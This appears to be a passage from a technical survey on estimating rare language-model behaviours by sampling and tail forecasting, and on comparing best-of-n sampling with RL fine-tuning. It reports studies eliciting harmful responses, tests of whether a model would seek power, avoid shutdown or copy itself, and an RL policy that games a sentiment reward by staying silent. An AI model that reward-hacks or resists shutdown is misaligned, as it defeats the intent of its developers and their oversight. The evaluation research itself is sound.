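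An evaluator can avoid guessing p in advance by drawing until the behaviour has occurred k times. With k = 10, this takes 10/p draws on average and estimates p to within about a third. Stopping at the first occurrence and estimating p as one over the number of draws gives too high a value on average, because early finds inflate it. The average estimate is p log(1/p)/(1 − p), which is about 11.5 times p when p = 10⁻⁵. For k ≥ 2, the estimate (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of draws, removes this bias. The search still needs a cap, and if it reaches the cap without an occurrence, the 3/n limit applies.

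All of this assumes that the evaluator recognises the behaviour. An evaluator that misses half the occurrences doubles the upper limit on p. False alarms are worse for rare behaviours. If p is 10⁻⁵ and the evaluator wrongly flags one response in 1,000, then 99% of the flagged responses are false alarms.

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it checks only one response per request. They sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests at temperature 1 and used a trained judge to mark harmful responses. For comparison, they also generated one response per request by always choosing the most likely token.

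| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one greedy response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of draws can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more of them when each request was sampled over 1,000 times.

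The last column is sensitive to the judge's false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one draw for 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. The Olmo figure implies a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 50,000 on that model's responses, but the rate may be higher on other models.

### Two averages over prompts

Prompts can differ widely in p even when they ask for the same thing. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the estimated probability of a harmful response often shifted by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording and 0.19 for the highest-scoring rewording. Testing one wording thoroughly therefore gives little assurance about the others.

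The average of p over prompts is a poor guide to how many draws a search will need. Suppose 99 prompts have p = 0.1 and one has p = 10⁻⁶. The search then needs about 10,000 draws per prompt on average, and the one hard prompt accounts for 99.9% of them. An estimate based on the average p, which is 0.099, would be only about 10 draws per prompt. If the behaviour is impossible on even one prompt, the average number of draws is infinite.

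The prompts with the highest p matter most for the number of occurrences in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 10⁻⁸. Over 100 million uses, the behaviour then occurs about 1,000 times, almost always on prompts with p = 0.1. Ten thousand draws on one ordinary prompt would almost certainly not produce the behaviour, while one draw on each of 10,000 random prompts would have about a 10% chance of producing it.

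To estimate the rate per use from a fixed number of draws, it is best to use each random prompt once, provided new prompts take no effort to obtain, because repeated draws on one prompt add less information about the others. The 3/n limit then applies to the average of p over prompts. Finding out how p varies between prompts requires repeated draws on each prompt.

### How exponential curves average to a power law

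If each draw on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k draws fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The failure rate averaged over many prompts often falls much more slowly.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, documented this for problems where success is desirable. They drew 10,000 responses per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F) and programming contests (CodeContests). For SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, they made 250 attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct response:

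| Model and task | One draw | Many draws |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 draws) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 draws) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 draws) |

The MATH figures include any correct final answer, however the model reached it, so some successes may be lucky guesses. Eight Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 draws per problem, but p for any one problem could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴.

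For most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage fell roughly as a power of k. When coverage is high, this quantity is close to the share of problems still unsolved. The fit was approximate, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs clearly deviated from the power law.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already modelled coverage as an average over items with different failure probabilities. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out which distributions of p produce a power law. Let f(p) be the density of p over prompts, and suppose that f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1) near zero, for some b > 0. The average failure rate after k draws is

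∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for given b. To see this, substitute p = z/k, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does. For large k, (1 − z/k)^k is close to e^(−z), and the density contributes C z^(b−1) k^(1−b). Together with the factor 1/k from the substitution, this leaves C k^(−b) times the integral of z^(b−1) e^(−z), which is Γ(b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k requires a density of this form near zero.

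The simplest case is a uniform distribution of p, for which b = 1 and the failure rate after k draws is exactly 1/(k + 1). Half of all searches succeed on the first draw, and 1% are still unsuccessful after 99. The average waiting time is infinite in this case and whenever b is 1 or less, so a developer setting a sampling budget for a set of prompts should base it on the share of prompts on which the search needs to succeed, not on the average waiting time. At b = 0.3, halving the share of prompts that still fail takes about ten times as many draws.

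Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on Brown's data for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and on another team's data from repeated attempts to get harmful responses from frontier models with 159 prompts. Failure rates on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with more attempts, and the distributions of p generally had tails close to the required form. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception. The attempts eventually succeeded on every prompt, so its distribution had no tail of very low probabilities, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law, as the theory predicts.

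A power law can't continue indefinitely on a finite set of prompts. Once k is well above one over the smallest nonzero p, the curve becomes exponential again, or levels off if some prompts have p = 0. With 10,000 draws per prompt, the data contain little information about values of p well below 10⁻⁴, so extending the line to a million draws assumes the distribution keeps its shape there.

### Predicting many draws from a few

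*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why extending a straight line through a plot of failures against k on logarithmic scales often gives poor predictions. The plotted points come from the same draws, so they are not independent, and they have different variances. A small budget may also show only the early part of the curve. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. At k = 10, the first term makes up 74% of it. At k = 10,000, the first term alone gives a failure rate of 0.009%, while the true rate is 0.8%.

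Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, to the unknown values of p. The fit directly uses the number of draws and successes for each prompt, so a prompt with no successes in 20 draws suggests that p is low without implying that it is zero. The fitted distribution gives the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k for any k.

They also change which prompts get the draws, giving each new draw to the prompt with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favour of the prompt with the fewest draws. In a simplified version of the problem with known p, they show that the best number of draws for a prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). This is largest when p is near 1/(2k), so a prediction for k = 10,000 depends most on prompts with p around 5 × 10⁻⁵. The practical rule can go wrong if the behaviour is impossible on some prompts, because draws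 from those prompts never succeed and the rule gives them most of the draws. The analysis excludes this case by assuming that every p is above zero.

On MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), the method's predictions were closest to the results of 10,000 actual draws per prompt. Straight-line extrapolation often predicted success rates above 100%. On the real data, it was unclear how much of the benefit came from the allocation rule and how much from the better fit, though the rule helped in simulations with a few very hard prompts. The tests also could not check values of p below 10⁻⁴. The method assumes independent draws with a fixed p, so it does not cover attempts informed by earlier failures.

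### Forecasting the queries most likely to show the behaviour

The power law above depends on the prompts with the lowest p. An evaluator worried about deployment cares most about the prompts with the highest p, which a small test set may not include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the test queries to the upper tail of the distribution of p.

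A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that a single sampled response to it shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific text, a program can compute p without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. This takes one pass through the model, whether p is 10⁻² or 10⁻²⁰. However, the result excludes other wordings of the same content. If 1,000 wordings were equally likely, the probability of the behaviour would be 1,000 times higher than the computed value.

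The method then has three steps:

1. Compute p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least ψ.
3. Extend the line to find Q(n), the value of p that only one query in n exceeds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the largest of a large number of values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls exponentially. Rearranging the line gives

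−log Q(n) = A n^(−c)

with A and c from the fit. Since −log p is the KL divergence from a query's ordinary responses to those that show the behaviour, the formula describes how the smallest such divergence among n queries shrinks as n grows.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁹ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q by two thirds:

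| One query in | has p above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 million | 0.017 |

A test that draws one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not produce the behaviour. The average p of those queries would typically be around 10⁻⁹, which would give an estimate of 0.1 occurrences in 100 million uses. Averaging over the extrapolated distribution instead gives about 13 occurrences, more than 90% of them from queries rarer than one in 10,000.

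The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the second threshold were 10^(−6.5) instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for one query in a million would be 0.0036, about a fifth as high. Even a perfect fit can't predict the maximum exactly, because the maximum depends on which queries arrive. For 100,000 queries in this example, the highest p would fall between 0.0006 and 0.027 about 90% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

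Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit information about it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, with multiple-choice questions on whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

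| Forecast | Tail fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p for a specific harmful text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p for a harmful keyword above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful text, one draw per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest p for a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts with p for a misaligned answer above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the highest p, 72% of the tail-fit forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86% were when the forecast went from 900 queries to 90,000. Since the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The tail fit underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%. The small errors for misaligned answers are less impressive because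 there were only two possible answers, so the highest probabilities were already large and had little room to grow.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated p by sampling 100 to 500 responses per query and checking for a keyword anywhere in each response. Forecasts of the highest p were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for using the highest value in the test set. The forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries.

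Estimating p from samples adds noise that exact probabilities don't have. If 10,000 queries all had a p of exactly 1%, the highest observed rate in 100 draws per query would usually be 6% or 7%, and the tail fit would extrapolate from this noise. An evaluator can check for this by drawing fresh responses for the ten highest queries, which takes few extra samples because the fit uses only those ten. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top.

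The forecast's most important assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This fails if users find new applications or adversaries adapt their queries to the model. The tail must also have the assumed shape, and the test set must be large enough to reach it. The experiments never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses requires extrapolating by six. A developer can at least average forecasts over many test sets, which reduced the error from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude in the threshold experiments on harmful keywords.

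Angell and colleagues made a related forecast using estimated probabilities of any harmful response rather than of one fixed text. They split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the estimates from 30% of them predicted the highest p in the rest well. Their description suggests that they split individual rewordings rather than whole requests. If so, almost every request had versions on both sides, which made the test easier than predicting behaviour on unfamiliar requests. Their formula also relies on the observed distribution of p, so without a tail fit it can't forecast a p higher than any in the test set.

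### Estimating very low probabilities without waiting for an occurrence

When the behaviour has no fixed text and is too rare to sample, one way to estimate its probability is to sample from a different distribution and reweight the draws, as in the rare-event methods of earlier sections. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt related techniques from statistical physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Angell and colleagues describe that work as sampling from a tilted model distribution, with experiments on the readability of stories written by a small model.

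Another option is to extrapolate from the model's internal activations. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this method with importance sampling. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a model produce a particular token. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, eight input distributions, and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

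Each method could run the model 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times, too few to expect even one occurrence. The researchers estimated the true values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, that many runs give only about four occurrences, so the estimate is uncertain by about half.

The main activation method splits the model's final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every first part from n runs with every second part, producing n² artificial activations. With 65,000 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimated probability is the share of them that would produce the token. The method doesn't need to find any input that produces the token.

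The estimate relies on the assumption that the two parts are independent. Suppose the token requires an unusual value of both parts, and each occurs in one run out of 10,000. If the parts are independent, the probability of the token is 10⁻⁸. If the unusual values always occur together, it is 10⁻⁴, and if they never do, it is zero. Parts that are uncorrelated overall can still depend on each other in such rare cases.

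In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were better than a constant guess. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation where finding an example is infeasible. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, searching for an input with a given output would be hopeless, but treating the output as random would give the right probability. Their tests covered single tokens and inputs made of independently chosen tokens, which is very different from estimating how often a deployed system would carry out a harmful plan. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers the same setting and range of probabilities with a newer method that also uses final-layer activations.

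An evaluator who can only send prompts and read responses cannot use methods that need activations. For that case, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution cause extreme resource consumption. Its estimates for ten open-weight and two frontier models varied substantially with both the model and the prompt distribution. An evaluator who expects a different prompt distribution in deployment therefore has to estimate the rate again.

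## Comparing sampling with reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model's weights so that a single draw is more likely to earn a high reward. To replace RL with sampling, a developer needs to know how many base-model draws it takes to match one draw from the trained model. Matching the trained model's whole distribution of responses takes at least exp(KL) draws, because selecting among N draws can produce a KL divergence from the base model of at most log N nats. If the draws only have to match the trained model's success rate, a few dozen can be enough, even when the KL divergence is enormous.

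### What a trained divergence would cost in draws

Matching a model 10 nats from the base model takes at least 22,000 draws, as noted earlier, and matching one 20 nats away takes at least 485 million. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats and 1.3 billion to reach 20.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, trained models with exactly these two limits. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an RL policy initialized from Mixtral wrote the teacher's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply was. A conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the policy's architecture kept its total divergence from Mixtral within the limit.

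With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and each empty reply earned the neutral reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the 256 tokens. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy could not reliably keep the student silent, but it used nearly all of its divergence to move toward that behavior. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time and to those of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time. These results come from three training runs at each limit. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had earned much less reward.

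Most of the divergence fell in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral itself gives further silence a high probability, so staying silent adds little divergence. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the limit, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

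The minimum of 485 million samples applies to drawing whole conversations and keeping one. A program that selected each reply separately could produce a silent teacher with far fewer samples.

### Small divergences per token

Spread over a 256-token transcript, 20 nats is only 0.078 nats per token. Training on verifiable rewards, such as whether a final answer is correct, can produce similar figures. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on maths problems in two ways, with RL and with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. They then measured the divergence from the base model on maths problems (MATH-500) and on a test of following instructions (IFEval). If their figures are averages in nats over the tokens that the trained model writes, a 500-token response implies the following:

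| Training and test | KL per token | KL per response (nats) | Minimum draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, maths | 0.084 | 42 | 2 × 10^18 |
| RL, instructions | 0.019 | 9.5 | 13,000 |
| Supervised, maths | 0.372 | 186 | 6 × 10^80 |
| Supervised, instructions | 0.283 | 142 | 3 × 10^61 |

RL moved the model much less than supervised fine-tuning did, but on maths the shift was still far larger than selection among complete responses could reproduce.

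The changes from RL fine-tuning are concentrated in a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions. The next-token distributions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with a recipe called SimpleRL, and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO, a less restrictive method. The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, but used a token from the RL model wherever the two distributions differed strongly. For SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per response raised accuracy from 8% to the RL model's 25%. For DAPO, replacing about 280 raised it from 8% to 44%.

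A few dozen changes are still too many for sampling to reproduce. If the base model had a 50% chance of making each of 38 choices, it would make all of them once in 275 billion responses, which corresponds to 26 nats. The team's measurements can't replace this rough figure because they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds 0.69 nats at any position and so doesn't show how unlikely a choice was.

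Some other studies also measure a quantity that does not give the number of draws. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) estimates KL(π_ref ‖ π) and finds it smaller after RL than after supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains the difference by arguing that, among the many ways to solve a new task, RL on the model's own samples tends to find those closest to the base model in KL divergence.

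Divergence is also a poor guide to how much a model has improved. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), the most accurate of three models trained on school maths problems kept a relatively low KL divergence throughout training.

### Paying only for the change in outcome

Most developers want the trained model's success rate and don't need its exact wording. Suppose that on one prompt the base model answers correctly with probability p and the trained model, π_RL, with probability q. Reducing each response to "correct" or "incorrect" can't increase the divergence, by the data processing inequality, so

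KL(π_RL ‖ π_ref) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The right-hand side is the divergence between the outcome distributions. By the chain rule, the rest of the KL divergence comes from changes in how probability is distributed among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones, such as changes in length, phrasing and choice of method. A sampler does not have to make these changes.

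If training raises the success rate from 5% to 60%, the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is 1.1 nats when measured only on whether answers are correct. The divergence over full responses could be 42 nats, in which case about 41 of them would come from changes in how the model writes its answers. Drawing n samples from the base model and using a perfect checker to select a correct one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^n, which reaches 60% at n = 18.

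A program that checks each draw and stops at the first correct one uses 12 draws on average. This average equals q/p, the density ratio of a correct outcome, and no selection rule can match the success rate with fewer. The exponential of the outcome divergence, 3.1, underestimates the number of draws needed, for the same reason as with graded rewards.

| Base success | Trained success | Outcome KL (nats) | Draws allowed | Average draws, stopping early |
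|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1.1 | 18 | 12 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.6 | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 60% | 2.1 | 92 | 60 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 4.9 | 9,163 | 6,000 |

The outcome has to include everything the developer cares about. If answers must also be short, and only a tenth of the base model's correct answers are short, the base success rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. Reaching 60% then takes 183 draws instead of 18.

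The calculation applies to each prompt separately. If the base model had an 8% chance of solving each AIME problem, four draws per problem with a perfect checker would beat the SimpleRL model's 25%. But if it always solved 8% of the problems and never solved the rest, its score would stay at 8% however many draws it took.

### A measured exchange rate

A perfect checker is often unavailable, so a model has to pick the best draw. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured the effect for image generation. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the RL version had learned to draw the objects, colours and positions that a prompt asks for. On 398 new prompts, a single image from the base model was correct 41.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the RL version. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it.

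With a perfect picker, 7.5 base images matched one RL image. When a vision-language model picked the image, its choice was correct for 58.8% of prompts with 16 base images and only 60.3% with 32. The 16 images included a correct one for 75.6% of prompts, so much of the shortfall was due to the picker. People who judged the selected images also found best-of-16 worse than the RL model, but by 5.5 and 6.5 points in two checks instead of 9.3.

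The average exchange rate combines two different kinds of prompt. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, a person looking through eight base images found a correct one for 52% of prompts, while a single RL image was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, a person needed only three base images to match one RL image. A developer who used the average of 7.5 draws for every prompt would draw more images than needed for most prompts and far too few for the rest.

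### Reward against divergence

Older work compares the two methods by plotting reward against KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in a 2022 study of overoptimisation. According to Cohen and colleagues, the study used a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the base model's responses. The researchers optimised the proxy and used the KL divergence from the base model to measure how far the optimisation had gone. The proxy score followed the square-root relation under both best-of-n and RL, while the real reward rose and then fell along a roughly quadratic curve.

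Such plots may overstate the divergence of best-of-n. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the studies that found the square-root relation treated the upper bound log n − (n − 1)/n as exact.

Cohen and colleagues also offer an explanation for the fall in real reward. A model trained to imitate people still gives some probability to simple behaviours that people would almost never show, and RL can amplify these at a moderate KL divergence. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, yet a policy 10 nats from the base model could largely adopt this behaviour.

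Reward can grow with the square root of KL divergence under both sampling and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, but with different multipliers, so the shared square-root relationship isn't enough to work out how much sampling matches a given amount of fine-tuning. For pass-or-fail rewards, it is more informative to compare the two methods' success rates at the same number of draws.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model's reach

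Sampling can replace RL only on problems that the base model sometimes solves. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these include nearly all the problems the RL-trained model can solve. They compared base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct response in k draws. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six maths benchmarks, and also ran tests on programming and visual reasoning.

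The RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models with one draw per problem, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of draws. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 draws. In a separate comparison of six RL algorithms, the trained model's success rate with one draw was about 43 points below the base model's with 256 draws. During training, success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one draw but fell with 256 draws.

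In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on programming contests with a 7-billion-parameter model. Pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, and pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%.

Critics object that a model can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a response only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that the trained models outperform the base models at every k. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand some of the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 school maths problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. These checks are reassuring but cover few problems. Lucky guesses also can't explain the results on programming tasks, where a program has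 to pass a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions, because it assigns them a low perplexity, meaning a high average probability per token. This evidence comes from two AIME problems, and it is a poor guide to how many draws the base model would need. If the trained model's solutions have a perplexity of 1.2 under the base model and 1.1 under the trained model, the difference in log-probability is 0.087 nats per token, or about 44 nats over 500 tokens. The base model would therefore almost never write the same solutions in the same proportions, though it can still match the trained model's success rate with different solutions.

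Other experiments found that RL extended the model's reach:

- Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on progressively harder problems with longer response limits. It beat its base model at every k they report up to 32, though many of the crossovers found by Yue and colleagues came later than that.
- In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), where models write code that draws a described picture, RL raised the best-of-N score throughout the measured range. Straight lines fitted to the curves met only at between a million and 100 million samples. This is an extrapolation, and the comparison was with an early training checkpoint instead of the untrained model.
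- In Bhatnagar's image study, the RL model solved 20 prompts that the base model missed in up to 128 tries, and the base model solved 3 that the RL model missed. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of the 20.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current training mainly preserves the base model's range of solutions, but reports the objection that this holds only in fields where the base model was already well trained. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites both sides, including a study in which training occasionally produced correct solutions that the base model had not been observed to produce.

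The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a solution is only ever "out of reach" within some number of draws. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough draws, even random tokens would form a correct solution. In the maths and programming tests, a few hundred draws and a reliable checker were usually enough to match RL, but on tasks where the base model is weak, even a thousand draws may not be enough. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result.

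RL seldom reaches further, partly because it also has to find its successes by sampling. GRPO, for example, draws a group of responses to each training prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about problems at the edge of a model's ability. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in 1,000, only 0.8% of groups contain a correct response.

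### Training once or sampling for every prompt

The number of prompts at which training becomes cheaper than sampling follows from three costs. Measure everything in base-model draws, and let T be the cost of training, N the average number of draws per prompt, and s the cost of checking one draw. If the two methods perform equally well and a response from the trained model costs one draw, training is cheaper after

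M = T / (N(1 + s) − 1)

prompts. Bhatnagar uses this formula with costs in seconds. An image took 1.75 seconds and picking added 0.04 seconds per image, so best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt. At that rate, 1,000 GPU-hours of training pay for themselves after about 134,000 prompts. The original training run took about 2,000 hours, which doubles the figure. A newer method needs about 90 hours on faster hardware, which lowers it to about 36,000.

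For a language model, the size of a training run gives an estimate of T. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), each step of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model drew eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and the best checkpoint came at step 460, after about 471,000 responses. If weight updates and other overhead triple the compute, T is about 1.4 million draws.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a planning figure of about 28 hours on one H100 GPU for a model of this size, and recommends adding 20–30% for failed runs. With that margin included, the same GPU time would produce 1.2 to 1.3 million draws at an assumed ten responses per second. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a run that used even less compute, reported as 96 hours on older A40 GPUs.

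The table assumes T = 1.4 million, a trained success rate of 60%, and a free, perfect checker. The last column shows how often a group of eight responses would contain at least one correct response at the start of training.

| Base success | Average draws to match | Break-even prompts | Groups with a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 128,000 | 34% |
| 1% | 60 | 24,000 | 7.7% |
| 0.01% | 6,000 | 240 | 0.08% |

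Training makes up for the compute it uses fastest where the base model almost never succeeds, but the model also has the fewest successes to learn from there. The last row is therefore realistic only if skills learned on easier problems carry over or the reward credits partial success. In Bagirov and colleagues' programming experiment, rewarding the share of tests passed produced the improvement reported above, while rewarding only complete solutions lowered pass@1 from 21.1% to 9.2%.

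The break-even point also depends on response length. If the trained model's responses are three times as long as the base model's, each takes about as much compute as three draws from the base model, and the break-even point in the first row rises from 128,000 to about 157,000 prompts.

A developer who is satisfied with best-of-n can also use distillation, which trains a model to produce similar output in a single draw. Bagirov and colleagues describe several ways to do it. Some methods train on the contrast between the best and worst responses in a batch. Another estimates how each response ranks among the base model's responses and updates the model accordingly. The developer can also target best-of-n directly with RL by using the log-percentile as the reward, because the best-of-n distribution is exactly the base model's distribution tilted by the log-percentile.

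Distillation starts to save compute after the model has served about as many prompts as it was trained on, whatever the value of n. For example, running best-of-64 on 10,000 training prompts takes 640,000 draws, the same as serving 10,000 prompts with best-of-64. This estimate leaves out the compute for weight updates. The distilled model also only approximates best-of-n, and it may do worse on prompts unlike those in its training set.

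Sampling remains the better choice when there are few prompts, the reward changes often, or the developer can't change the weights. It can also use more draws on hard prompts and stop early on easy ones.

The two methods can also be combined. In Bhatnagar's study, picking the best of 16 images from the RL model raised its success rate from 68.0% to 77.8%. But since RL can lower the success rate at large k, a developer who has a reliable checker and can draw hundreds of samples should measure pass@k for both the base and RL models before deciding which to sample from.
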